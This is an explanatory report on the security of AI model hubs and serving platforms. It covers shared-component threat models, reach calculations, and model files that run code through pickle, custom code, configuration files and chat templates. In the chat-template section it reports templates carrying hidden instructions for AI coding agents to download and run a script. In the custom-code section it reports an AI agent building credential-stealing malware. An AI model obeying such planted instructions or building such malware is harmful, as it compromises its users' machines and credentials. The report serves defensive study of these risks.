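# Security of platforms that host many AI models: how one compromise reaches the models they serve, and how it is detected

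## What model hubs and serving platforms are made of

A model hub stores AI models and distributes them by name. A developer who needs a translation model usually finds one on a hub instead of training one, then copies its name into a program, which downloads the files. Hugging Face, a New York company founded in 2016, runs the largest hub; ModelScope, a Chinese hub, is much smaller. A serving platform runs models on its own machines, so users can send questions and receive answers over the internet without owning special hardware. On both kinds of service, many models from unrelated developers share storage and software, and often processors.

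The simplest hubs only distribute files, and whoever downloads a model runs it on a laptop or a company's servers. Other platforms run customers' models for them. Replicate, for instance, takes a packaged model from a developer, starts it when requests come in and charges for the computing time. A gateway, such as OpenRouter, forwards each request to a company that runs the model and passes the answer back, without running any models itself. Stripe paid more than $7 billion for OpenRouter in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which suggests how valuable gateways have become.

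Many services combine these arrangements. Hugging Face does all three: it distributes files, runs small web applications called Spaces, and forwards requests to outside companies through its Inference Providers service. Knowing that a model is on Hugging Face is therefore not enough to identify the machines and software it depends on.

### How large the hubs are

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared fifteen hubs in July 2024 and reported 752,269 models on Hugging Face and 5,749 on ModelScope. Hugging Face's total has therefore roughly quadrupled in a little over two years. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, uses Hugging Face's own figures for autumn 2026 to put the number of applications on the platform, called Spaces, at 1.5 million. It also gives about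 2 million new repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year.

Replicate and ModelScope are far smaller. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,340 public applications from Replicate and 8,604 from ModelScope up to December 2025 for *Your Space is My Zone*, a security study of applications on three platforms. The Replicate figure is a minimum because the platform's official listing returned only 5,325 applications, and the researchers found the rest by querying developers' accounts and trying the names of well-known GitHub users and organisations.

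Hardly anyone uses most of these models. In the first seven months of 2026, 1.5% of Hugging Face's model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Three million is therefore a fair estimate of how many models share the same infrastructure, but it overstates how many have users who could be harmed.

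Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027.

### The files that make up a model

On disk, a model is a folder of files. Most of its size comes from the weights, the numbers produced by training, and a large language model has many billions of them. A configuration file describes how the weights fit together, including the model's type and the number and width of its layers. The tokenizer splits text into short pieces called tokens and gives each one a number, because the model computes only with numbers. A chat template turns a conversation into a single piece of text in the format the model expects, with markers to show who wrote each part.

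Small files matter for security because anyone who can edit the chat template can change the format in which every conversation reaches the model, without changing the weights.

Of the fifteen model file formats that Zhao and colleagues examined, four store only weights. The other eleven can also store the model's structure, and files in several of those eleven can run code on the computer that loads them.

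### Upload and automatic processing

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing one further) to answer questions about tax law. To publish it, she opens an account on a hub and creates a repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change. Hugging Face stores models, datasets and Spaces as repositories in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use. The repository's name is the account name followed by the model name, and most programs use that name to request the model.

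If she uploads from a script, the script identifies itself with an access token, a secret string that stands in for a password. Whoever holds the token can do whatever it permits, from reading one private model to overwriting everything in the account. The model already shares the list of names and the system that checks tokens with every other model on the hub.

The platform then scans the uploaded files. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, a malware scanner checks every file at each commit, Git's term for a saved change. Hugging Face also runs a scanner for pickle files, a Python format that can carry code, and another for passwords and keys that developers have accidentally left in their files. These scanners are shared components because the same programs read every user's uploads. They are meant to inspect files without running them.

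Format conversion requires more trust. Many users prefer a safer or faster format than the one in which a developer uploaded a model, so a hub may offer to convert it. The converter has to open the original file, which in some formats is enough to run code hidden inside. It also needs permission to save the converted copy, often in the developer's repository. The same service therefore handles files from strangers and holds credentials for other people's repositories, which is a risky combination. Gu and colleagues describe a flaw in Hugging Face's official conversion application that let attackers impersonate the conversion bot and tamper with arbitrary applications on the platform.

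### Storage and download

The tax model's files now go into storage. Hugging Face keeps all its repositories in one storage system, Xet, which splits large files into chunks. A chunk that appears in several files needs to be stored only once. This saves a lot of space because thousands of models on the hub are slight variations on the same few originals. It also means that two repositories with different owners and separate permissions can depend on the same stored bytes. Xet has to split and reassemble uploaded files, but it doesn't need to load them as models.

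A user who wants the tax model normally downloads it through a client library, which is software that handles the connection to the hub. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes the company's own client library, which uploads and downloads files. Higher-level libraries turn the files into a working model, and more than a dozen of them support the hub directly. Usually the user writes one line of code containing the model's name, and the libraries find the repository, download the files and load them into memory.

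For a hub that only distributes files, the path ends here. Any code in the model runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions, not on the hub's servers. However, everyone who downloads a model uses the same client library, whichever model they pick.

### Running the model on a platform

The developer may also want a web page where anyone can ask the model a tax question. For that she needs an application, which combines the model with a small program that takes the question and displays the answer. The platform runs the application in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs. The operating system keeps the container separate from other programs on the same machine.

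The three platforms that Gu and colleagues studied differ in who builds the container. On Hugging Face and ModelScope, developers upload source code, and the platform builds the container and rebuilds it whenever the code changes. The platform's build machines therefore carry out instructions that an outsider wrote. On Replicate, developers build the container on their own computers with a tool called Cog and upload the result, so Replicate first runs the outsider's code when the application starts. ModelScope reduces the risk by requiring developers to start from its official base images, the ready-made layers on which a container rests, while Hugging Face accepts any base image.

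The finished container then goes to a cluster, a group of machines managed as a single pool. All three platforms manage their clusters with Kubernetes, a widely used program that picks a machine for each container and starts more copies when requests pile up. Cluster management, the credentials and the build service make up the platform's control systems, the parts that control what runs where and who may change it.

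Gu and colleagues tested how well the platforms' clusters keep applications apart. They wrote a chatbot that ran whatever they typed as a system command and deployed it privately on each platform. They found none of the known weaknesses they checked for between applications, such as exposed cluster credentials, unsafe shared disks or failures to separate networks. This is reassuring, but they checked only for known problems and could not see the platforms' internals.

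Inside a single application there was much less separation. Requests from different users could share a container and a log, and none of the three platforms deleted temporary files between sessions, leaving that to developers. A malicious user who alters a running application can therefore harm later users. Applications also tend to hold their own credentials for a database or some other paid service. Hugging Face and ModelScope place these in the container's environment, where the application's code can read them, and Replicate sends them to the application inside requests. An attacker who controls the application can obtain them in either case.

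All three platforms also let developers duplicate someone else's application, including its code. On Replicate, this can happen without the user asking, because training a new model through an existing application creates a new application in the user's account containing the original's code.

### Serving engine, gateway and user

An application with few users can load its model with an ordinary library. A busy service uses a serving engine such as vLLM or Triton, a program that loads the weights into the memory of a GPU or similar processor and computes answers for many requests at once. The engine reads the uploaded configuration file to lay out the model. The engine, or a program running alongside it, also applies the uploaded tokenizer and chat template to each incoming message. The platform's own software therefore has to interpret all of these uploaded files.

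Platforms share resources at this stage mostly to save money. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee et al., 2026), a survey of how data centres serve language models, describes the work in two phases. First the engine processes the whole prompt in parallel. Then it produces the answer one token at a time, passing all the model's weights through the processor again for each token. Doing this for a single user leaves most of the machine's capacity unused, so engines group requests from many users and compute them together. They also keep intermediate results for text the model has already processed. This KV cache takes up tens of gigabytes in a long session, and some services reuse it across requests.

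Noor and colleagues explain that giving every customer separate processors is unattractive because a processor tied to one service often sits partly idle, and loading a large model from scratch can take from tens of seconds to minutes. Platforms therefore run the models and requests of many customers, called tenants, on the same hardware. The survey lists leaks of one tenant's prompts to another among the drawbacks of sharing memory and caches.

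Users' requests usually reach the engine through a request gateway, which checks the access token, counts usage for billing and chooses a machine that has the model loaded. On a platform that runs its own models, the gateway is only the entry point. An independent gateway such as OpenRouter forwards the request to another company, so it must hold credentials for that company's service, and customers' prompts and answers normally pass through it in readable form. It doesn't process uploaded model files, but all the models behind it still depend on it, because a gateway that alters a request or sends it to the wrong model changes the answer even if the model itself is sound.

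The person with the tax question sees none of this. She types into a box and reads the reply. The box may be on a website outside the platform, because Hugging Face lets other sites embed a Space in their pages.

### A bad model and a compromised shared component

Suppose the tax model's author hid harmful code in its files, or trained it to give wrong answers about one particular company. This harms the people who chose the model, including those who built other models from it, and they can be a large group if the model is popular. A developer who never used it is not affected as long as the platform keeps it contained. Containment fails if a converter or a build machine runs the harmful code with the platform's own credentials, because the code can then reach something that other models depend on.

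A compromised shared component can harm customers who never picked a dubious file or leaked a password. Gu and colleagues recall that Replicate once mistakenly placed several customers' applications on a shared network, where a malicious application could have interfered with the answers of other customers' models or stolen their private models. The owners would have found nothing wrong by inspecting their own models, because the fault lay in a network that they did not run and could not see.

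## Who can attack, by which route, and how many models each route reaches

Replicate's shared network exposed customers to anyone who could run an application on it. Someone with a stolen administrator password could have reached the same customers even if the network had been secure. Security engineers distinguish such routes by writing a threat model, a list of who might attack, what access each attacker starts with, and what that access puts at risk. On a platform with many models, the list also has to include how many models each attacker can reach.

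### Where attackers start

The table below gives six starting positions on a hub or serving platform, with the models exposed if the attacker gets no further.

| Position | Starting access | What the attacker can read or change | Models exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader of a model or dataset | An ordinary account | Their own files, which other people download and the platform's scanners and converters open | The uploaded model, or models trained on the dataset |
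| Fellow tenant | A customer account on shared machines | Response times; other tenants' prompts or weights if the separation fails | Models on the same machine, engine or cache |
| Thief of an account or token | Someone else's credentials | Whatever the credentials permit | Every model the credentials cover, and later models built from them |
| Intruder or insider in the control systems | Administrator credentials, or a foothold on an internal machine | Prompts, answers, stored weights, and the choice of which files run where | Up to every model on the platform |
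| Supplier of a software dependency | The right to publish new versions of a library or container image | Anything that the program using the dependency can read or change | Every model handled by a program that installs the bad version |
| Author of a base model | Control of the original weights and files | The base model's behaviour, and some of its derivatives' behaviour | The base model and the derivatives that keep the flaw |

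An uploader and an account thief can publish the same file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) treats them as separate attackers because the thief publishes under a reputable author's name. That author already has users, so the thief doesn't need to attract any. The study adds that a well-meaning contributor can expose the same users to attack by accidentally publishing insecure code.

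Another tenant on the same platform usually gains less access. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language models offered as services, describes an attacker who cannot see another customer's text but infers parts of it from response times. This attacker cannot change anything. The company running the service, by contrast, sees every prompt and answer and decides which model responds. An intruder who takes over the company's control systems sees much the same information.

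Zhou and colleagues classed anyone who controls training data, model files or loading software as a supply-chain attacker. This category is useful for sorting papers but not for counting how many models an attacker can reach, because one supply-chain attacker may reach a single model and another several hundred. Gu and colleagues considered malicious developers and malicious users, but assumed that the platforms were trustworthy. Their threat model therefore omits platform insiders, who may reach the most models.

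An attacker who enters by one route can gain the access that another route gives. For example, an uploader whose file runs inside a format converter can steal the converter's credentials and then do whatever an account thief could do. The table shows only direct exposure, so a platform has to trace dependencies to find indirect exposure.

### Drawing the dependency graph

The first step is to list the components. For the tax-law model described earlier, these would include the base model, the developer's account, the file store, the converter, the serving engine, the cluster credentials and the gateway. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) represents such a system as S = (C, D), where C is the set of components and D is the set of dependencies between them. It sorts components into five types (computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications).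 Accounts and credentials have no type of their own, so a platform using this scheme would have to add them, or its map would omit the token that can overwrite every model in an account.

The next step is to draw an arrow from each component to whatever depends on it. The serving engine and the base model each have an arrow to the tax model. The cluster credentials have an arrow to the serving engine, because anyone who holds them can replace the engine. A thief with the cluster credentials can therefore reach the tax model in two steps, without touching its repository.

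Dependencies differ in what they pass downstream. A library passes on code, which runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. A base model passes on learned behaviour, which later training may or may not remove. Wang and colleagues list nine kinds of dependency, including dataset to model and model to model, and warn that a fault in one component can spread to everything downstream.

Some arrows also cross a trust boundary, a line between parties that have no reason to trust each other. Zhou and colleagues identify five such boundaries in a model service. The three that matter most on a shared platform are between tenants, between customers and the provider, and between the provider and its suppliers. Each crossing needs a check that an attacker can't skip. If it lacks one, the map should show everything on the far side as reachable.

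The models a compromise can reach can be counted with a method from research on npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download shared packages. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) built a graph of 676,539 packages and about 4.5 million dependencies. They defined a package's reach as the set of all packages that depend on it, directly or through others. The equivalent on a model platform is to start at one component, follow every arrow and count the models. Zimmermann and colleagues exclude the starting package, but it makes sense to include a starting model because its own users are also at risk. A base model with 60 derivatives therefore has a reach of 61.

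When an account owns several models, adding up the reach of each can count some models twice. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid this for package maintainers by combining everything that a maintainer's packages reach and counting each package once. Suppose an account owns two base models, one with 60 derivatives and the other with 30, and ten of those derivatives are on both lists because they merge the two. Including the base models, the separate reaches add up to 61 + 31 = 92, but a thief who takes over the account reaches only 82 different models.

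A developer can follow the same arrows backwards to see how many outsiders she relies on. Using data up to April 2018, Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

The last step is to rank the components, because an average can hide how concentrated their reach is. Zimmermann and colleagues draw two graphs of six packages, each with an average reach of 5/6. A single package reaches all the others in one graph, while no package reaches more than three in the other. On npm itself, influence was so concentrated that vetting about 140 of more than 150,000 maintainers would have halved the risk from compromised maintainers. The figures for model hubs may be quite different, but this kind of concentration makes ranking worth the effort.

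Gu and colleagues found flaws on Hugging Face that varied widely in how many applications they affected. A fault in the handling of access tokens affected every application, and publicly readable logs affected every public application. A password written into an application's source code affected that application and any copies of it.

A route's reach is an upper limit on how much an attack through it affects. Many npm developers lock their dependencies to fixed versions, so a malicious new release doesn't reach them until they update the lock. A program that requests a fixed version of a model has similar protection. In both cases, security fixes also arrive late.

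### What ATLAS and the OWASP lists leave out

A platform can take its list of attack methods from *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *ATLAS* groups methods by what the attacker is trying to do, such as get in, steal credentials or move to other systems. Its entry on supply-chain compromise covers software (including serving engines), hardware, data, models, container registries and the tools that AI agents use. MITRE also rates how well established each method is. It rates attacks through software, data and models as "realized", those through container registries as "demonstrated", and those through hardware as only "feasible".

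One of the most useful entries for a shared platform in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is Lateral Movement, added in October 2025. It covers attackers moving from one system to another, with targets that include model registries and training pipelines. The security company Trend Micro contributed what it describes as the first ATLAS case study of an attack on AI infrastructure through cloud services and containers. Defenders can use these entries to find attack routes they have not mapped.

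ATLAS doesn't specify how many models an attacker can reach by each route, however. Its Valid Accounts entry covers both a token for a hobbyist's only model and a token that can overwrite every model a company serves. MITRE notes that stolen credentials may give an attacker write access to models in production, but the number of models depends on the platform.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in the 2025 list, covers risks from shared components, including services that merge or convert models, hijacked supplier accounts, attacks on shared cloud servers and data left in GPU memory. It also covers malicious adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a serving engine can add to a model.

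OWASP lists all of these under one heading, although some could reach one model and others hundreds. It writes mainly for people who build applications, and advises them to keep an inventory of the components their applications depend on. A platform operator with a compromised component needs the reverse, a list of every model that depends on that component.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August. Supply-chain risk fell from third place to fourth, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. Practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of the ranking's weight, and data from 7,714 incidents made up the rest. Neither measures how many models an incident reached, so a platform can learn little from the ranking about the danger from its shared components.

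Zhou and colleagues compared ATLAS and the 2025 OWASP list with other standards and found that several cover malicious model files, but none requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request. If an intruder in the control systems swapped one model for another, a customer could not reliably detect the swap from individual answers.

### Calculating the expected number of models affected

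Ranking by reach alone always puts control credentials for the whole platform at the top, however well the platform protects them. To allow for this, multiply each component's reach by the probability that an attacker compromises it, then add the results:

**Expected models affected = sum over all components of (probability of compromise × reach)**

The example below covers one year on a platform that hosts 1,000 models. Its probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic and don't estimate the risk on any real platform.

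| Component | Invented probability | Reach | Expected models affected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One isolated upload | 0.20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Base model with 60 derivatives | 0.02 | 61 | 1.22 |
| Serving engine shared by 400 models | 0.01 | 400 | 4 |
| Control credentials for all models | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2 |

The engine contributes the most to the overall risk, although other components are more likely to be compromised or reach more models. The upload is a hundred times more likely to be compromised than the control credentials, but it contributes a tenth as much.

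Each figure is for a single component, but a platform has many uploads. If 500 of its models were isolated uploads with the same probability, they would contribute 500 × 0.2 = 100 expected models, far more than the other three rows combined. The ranking therefore shows where protecting one component helps most, but it doesn't show that shared components cause most of the harm.

The four rows in the table add up to 7.42. This slightly overstates the number of different models affected, because a model counts twice if two compromises reach it. For a model that depends on the base model, the engine and the control credentials, adding the three failure probabilities gives a 3.2% chance of compromise, while the chance that at least one failure occurs is 3.17% if they are independent. The difference is small at these probabilities but grows as they rise.

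### Splitting one engine into four

Suppose the platform divides the engine's 400 models into four groups of 100, each with its own copy of the engine and its own 0.01 probability of compromise. The expected number of models affected is 4 × 0.01 × 100 = 4, the same as before.

If the groups fail independently, a single failure reaches 100 models instead of 400. The chance of at least one failure during the year rises from 1% to about 3.9%, but the chance of losing all four groups falls to one in 100 million. Many operators would accept more frequent failures in return for smaller ones, since they could move customers from a failed group to the other three.

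Now suppose that all four groups run the same version of the engine, and that 0.01 is the probability that an attacker finds and exploits a flaw in it. An attacker who can exploit the flaw in one group can exploit it in the others, so one flaw still reaches all 400 models. The chance of losing all of them is back at 1%, a million times higher than if the groups failed independently. The expected number of models lost is 4 in both cases, so an operator who looked only at that figure would miss the difference.

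A real split would lie somewhere in between. Separate machines and passwords protect the other three groups when a thief steals one group's password, but they don't protect any group from a bug in the engine code that all four share. The dependency graph can show this if the engine's code and each running copy are separate components. The code then has arrows to all four copies, and each copy has arrows only to its own 100 models.

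Gu and colleagues examined 972,546 applications and found that 139,475 of them, about one in seven, ran outdated development kits with known flaws that could let an attacker run code. Good separation between applications can stop a compromise of one from spreading to its neighbours, but an attacker can still exploit the same flaw separately in each application that shares the software.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

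The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. In the worked example, the control credentials would rank above the engine if their probability were above 0.004 instead of 0.002. That difference is probably too small to estimate for an event the platform may never have experienced. The engine's lead over the base model is more reliable, because the base model's probability would have to more than triple, from 0.02 to about 0.066, to close the gap. A platform can run the calculation with a high and a low estimate for each component and trust only the parts of the ranking that stay the same under both.

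Published research offers little help with the guesses. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work on the risks of the language-model supply chain and found 218 papers on data, models, prompts and code, but only 11 on platforms and 8 on the tools used to build and deploy models. Incident records can also understate a threat. Prompt injection, in which hostile text overrides a model's instructions, came first in OWASP's 2026 vote but would have fallen out of the top ten on incident data alone. According to Invicti, OWASP attributes this mainly to good defences, which leave fewer successful attacks to record in public databases. Those databases also omit incidents that nobody detects.

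Estimates of how many models each route reaches are only as reliable as the map of dependencies behind them. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, tried to trace the dependencies of 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. Only 2,008 listed the models they used, and 308 directly mentioned their datasets. Libraries were easier to find because developers list them in a standard file. A map drawn from public information would therefore cover software well but models and data poorly. It would also miss most of the platform's internal credentials and networks, which outsiders can't see and which may reach the most models.

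Leaving out a single arrow can change the result. Suppose one engine compromise in ten also gives the attacker the control credentials, perhaps because someone left a copy on the engine's machine. This adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the probability that the attacker gets the credentials, raising it from 0.002 to 0.003. The expected number of models lost through the credentials rises from 2 to 3, and the chance of losing all 1,000 goes up by half. Estimating each component's risk separately would miss this increase.

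Common causes create a similar problem. If an engineer's laptop holds both the token for publishing the base model and the password for the engine, one theft compromises both at once. The simple sum still gives the right average if both probabilities include the theft, but it doesn't show that the two losses will happen together, which could leave the platform without enough people or spare machines to recover. Adding the laptop to the map as a component, with arrows to the base model and the engine, fixes this.

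Finally, the formula gives every model equal weight. On Hugging Face, where a small share of models accounts for nearly all downloads, losing 400 abandoned models could matter less than losing one popular one. An operator can count users or daily requests instead. It also helps to keep separate totals for models whose data an attacker can read and models whose answers an attacker can change, since another tenant watching response times may be able to read data but not change answers.

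## Model files that run code when they are loaded

An uploader needs less than any other attacker described so far. An ordinary account and a file can be enough, because some model files contain instructions that software carries out when it opens them. The attack can finish before the model makes any predictions.

### How a pickle file runs code

Most AI developers work in Python, which comes with a module called pickle for saving objects from a running program and rebuilding them later. PyTorch, the most popular framework for building and training models, saves them with pickle.

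Suppose the developer of the tax-law model saves it this way. The model is made of nested objects, such as layers that contain tables of weights, and pickle records the steps for rebuilding them. Hugging Face calls the resulting file "basically a stack of instructions". Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe the small interpreter inside Python that follows these instructions in order. It keeps unfinished pieces on a pile and takes the most recent one first. For an honest file, loading goes roughly like this:

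1. An instruction names a function, such as one that turns stored numbers into a table of weights. The loader finds the function and puts it on the pile.
2. More instructions add the function's inputs, such as the location of the numbers.
3. Another instruction tells the loader to call the function with those inputs. The function runs, and its result goes on the pile.
4. Later instructions attach the result to a larger object or change its settings.
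5. A stop instruction ends the process, and the program receives whatever is on top of the pile as the finished model.

The file contains the function's name but not its code. According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, the loader has to find the code in software already on the computer. That software includes functions that delete files, open network connections and run operating-system commands. An attacker can name a command-running function in step 1 and supply a command in step 2, and the loader runs the command in step 3. The rest of the file can still rebuild a working model, so the victim may notice nothing.

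*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing an object can be as dangerous as calling a function. A pickle file can alter objects in the program that loads it, as well as those in the model.

The interpreter also runs each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the whole file is valid, as a security researcher explained in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. A damaged file can therefore run harmful code before loading fails with an error.

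Researchers have publicised these dangers since 2011, but people still use pickle because it is convenient and can save almost anything. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Newer models seem to use it less. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3%) created between July 2025 and June 2026. Comparing the two figures doesn't show how much pickle use has declined, because the later one leaves out older repositories that people may still download.

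### Restricting what pickle can call

A loader can refuse to call any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6, in a mode called weights-only loading. This mode would block the command in the example above, but it also blocks harmless models that need functions outside the list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that this mode couldn't load.

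Some library developers turn the restriction off. The developers of flair, a text-analysis library, did so because their models need functions that PyTorch doesn't approve. Anyone who loads a model through flair therefore loses PyTorch's protection, perhaps without realising it.

PickleBall, a loader built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each library's source code to work out which functions its benign models need. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 benign ones. A hub that adopted it would still have to decide how to handle benign models that fail to load.

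### Custom code in the repository

A model with a new design may need Python code that the standard libraries don't include, so its developer puts the code in the repository alongside the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading language models, can download and run this code, but only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The code then runs with the same permissions as the user's own program.

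In November 2026, an attacker used a new account to publish what looked like a small Llama language model on Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security company JFrog. The model's configuration file pointed to Python code that stole credentials and ran before the library read any weights. An AI agent had built the model, and the agent's own test leaked its API key and database password 14 seconds after the upload. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

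*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* measured how many models on five hubs rely on custom code:

| Hub | Share with custom loading code | Repositories with custom loading code | All model repositories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
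| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

On the three large hubs, the researchers identified these repositories by a tag or by file names, so the counts may include some models that would load without the extra code. The shares are small, but they include prominent models. The researchers cite the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that set off a wave of new repositories in January 2025.

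Tracing showed that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files in these repositories could run during loading. Automated tools flagged possible weaknesses in many of them, but most of the warnings don't point to an attack. On Hugging Face, 78% of one tool's findings concerned assertions, which check assumptions in code and are usually harmless. A malware-signature tool mostly matched a file format for 3D drawings. A third tool's most common finding was unsafe deserialization, which is more worrying. Custom code can therefore reintroduce the risk posed by pickle files even when the main weights are in a safer format.

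None of the five hubs fully isolated custom code while it ran. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution by hand, which is practical for its 16 repositories but would not be for a hub with two million.

### Configuration files that trigger code

A configuration file becomes dangerous when the software reading it treats one of its values as the name of something to run.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this fault in three libraries, published by NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. Each library used the tool Hydra to build parts of a model from names in the model's configuration file. The developers expected the names of their own components, but Hydra accepted the name of any function and called it with inputs from the same file. An attacker could therefore run code, much as with pickle, using a file that looked like a list of settings.

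All three developers have since restricted which names their libraries accept, and Unit 42 had seen no attacks through these flaws by December 2025. It also found that almost 50 libraries used by Hugging Face models relied on Hydra in some way. A library that uses Hydra is vulnerable only if it doesn't check the names first.

Other flaws let a configuration file run custom code even when the user has refused it. In one, a single field could make Transformers download code from another repository and run it with `trust_remote_code` turned off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* limits the flaw to versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x on computers with an optional package called kernels. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. By Pluto Security's dates,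 the vulnerable code was in circulation for about six months before it was fixed in March 2026.

In another case, Transformers took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file instead of the user's choice, so the uploader could allow code to run without the user's consent. This affected one type of image-matching model, according to *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

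The problem has affected Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, as well as Transformers. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers that let a malicious repository run code.

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder flaw, in which one loading path saved a stranger's Python file to the user's computer before asking for consent. The library still asked before running the file, and its other loading paths asked before saving anything. Perhaps these mistakes recur because a large library has many loading paths, and its developers have to put the consent check in the right place in each one.

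### Chat templates

A chat template is a small script that runs on every prompt, so an attacker who controls it can keep changing what the model reads.

In November 2026 the security firm malspark scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five models with malicious templates. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside* (2026) reports that people had downloaded the models 2,428 times. Two of the model files had a remote-control program for Windows hidden after the weights, and their templates made the model begin every reply with a command to unpack and run it. The templates in the other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script when the user typed a common phrase.

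In these cases the attack worked through text. The harmful command did nothing until a person or an agent ran it, so the danger depended on how much access the agent had. A coding agent that can run commands might have carried out the command, while a chatbot that can only display text would have shown its user a strange reply.

### Ordinary operations used for theft

Google's TensorFlow framework can save a model as a graph of operations to carry out for each prediction. Most of these operations are arithmetic, but some can read or write files or use the network. Developers use these for legitimate tasks such as loading a lookup table or recording debugging information. An attacker can combine the same operations to read a private file and send it to another computer.

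In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) used an AI agent to search TensorFlow's source code for operations that remain in a saved model and could be abused. They built two demonstration models. One sent a private file to an outside server, and the other fetched a malicious program and saved it on the victim's computer. The theft happened when the victim asked the model for a prediction, so a test that only loaded the model would have missed it.

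One defence is to use a format that limits the operations a model file can use. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, allows only a predefined set, though developers can extend it. This gives an attacker far fewer operations to exploit, but developers can't convert every model to ONNX.

### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, has no instruction for importing or calling code, so an attacker can't insert one into a model file. The file holds only the weights and a block of descriptive text. The loader reads the name, shape and position of each table of weights, then copies the numbers into memory.

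Independent auditors have reviewed the safetensors format. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found growing interest in it among developers and advises them to check that a model still performs properly after conversion.

A model's weights need code to produce answers, and the safetensors format doesn't protect against harmful instructions in that code. Salesforce's library accepted only safetensors files, but Unit 42 could still run code through the configuration file next to them. With Apple's library, the harmful instruction could be in the safetensors file's own metadata. The instruction ran only because the library passed the metadata to Hydra, which executed the instruction.

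Many developers also leave the old pickle file in the repository when they add a safetensors copy. According to Kellas and colleagues, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. A program that loads the pickle file gets no benefit from the safer copy.

Bugs in the software that reads model files are another risk. For example, some developers pack a model's files into an archive. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-ARV-100* describes how a malicious archive can contain file paths that lead outside the folder meant for its contents. An unpacking program that doesn't check these paths could overwrite other files on the computer. Safetensors is a simple format, which leaves less room for bugs, but its loader could still have some that a malicious file exploits.

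Finally, converting a model to safetensors keeps the same weights, including any backdoor trained into them. If someone trained the tax model to give wrong answers about one company, the converted model would still give them.

### Settings with "safe" in the name

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested whether loading methods advertised as secure really were. They compared five popular frameworks and five hubs, then looked for flaws in two tools whose developers promised secure loading of complete models: the safe mode of Keras, a framework for building neural networks, and Skops, which saves models made with the scikit-learn library. Both avoid pickle by describing the model in JSON, a text format for data.

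The researchers found six flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops, and each let a model file run code of the attacker's choice. Keras accepted the name of an ordinary Python function where it should have required a layer, and one of its own internal functions could turn safe mode off. With an older file format, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without telling the user. Skops sometimes checked one part of a description and then acted on another, and one of its features could silently switch to a loader based on pickle. The developers have fixed all six flaws.

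Both tools used JSON to name pieces of code, which the tools then found and ran, so using JSON did not make them safe. When Digregorio and colleagues reported one of the Keras flaws, Google's security team replied that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

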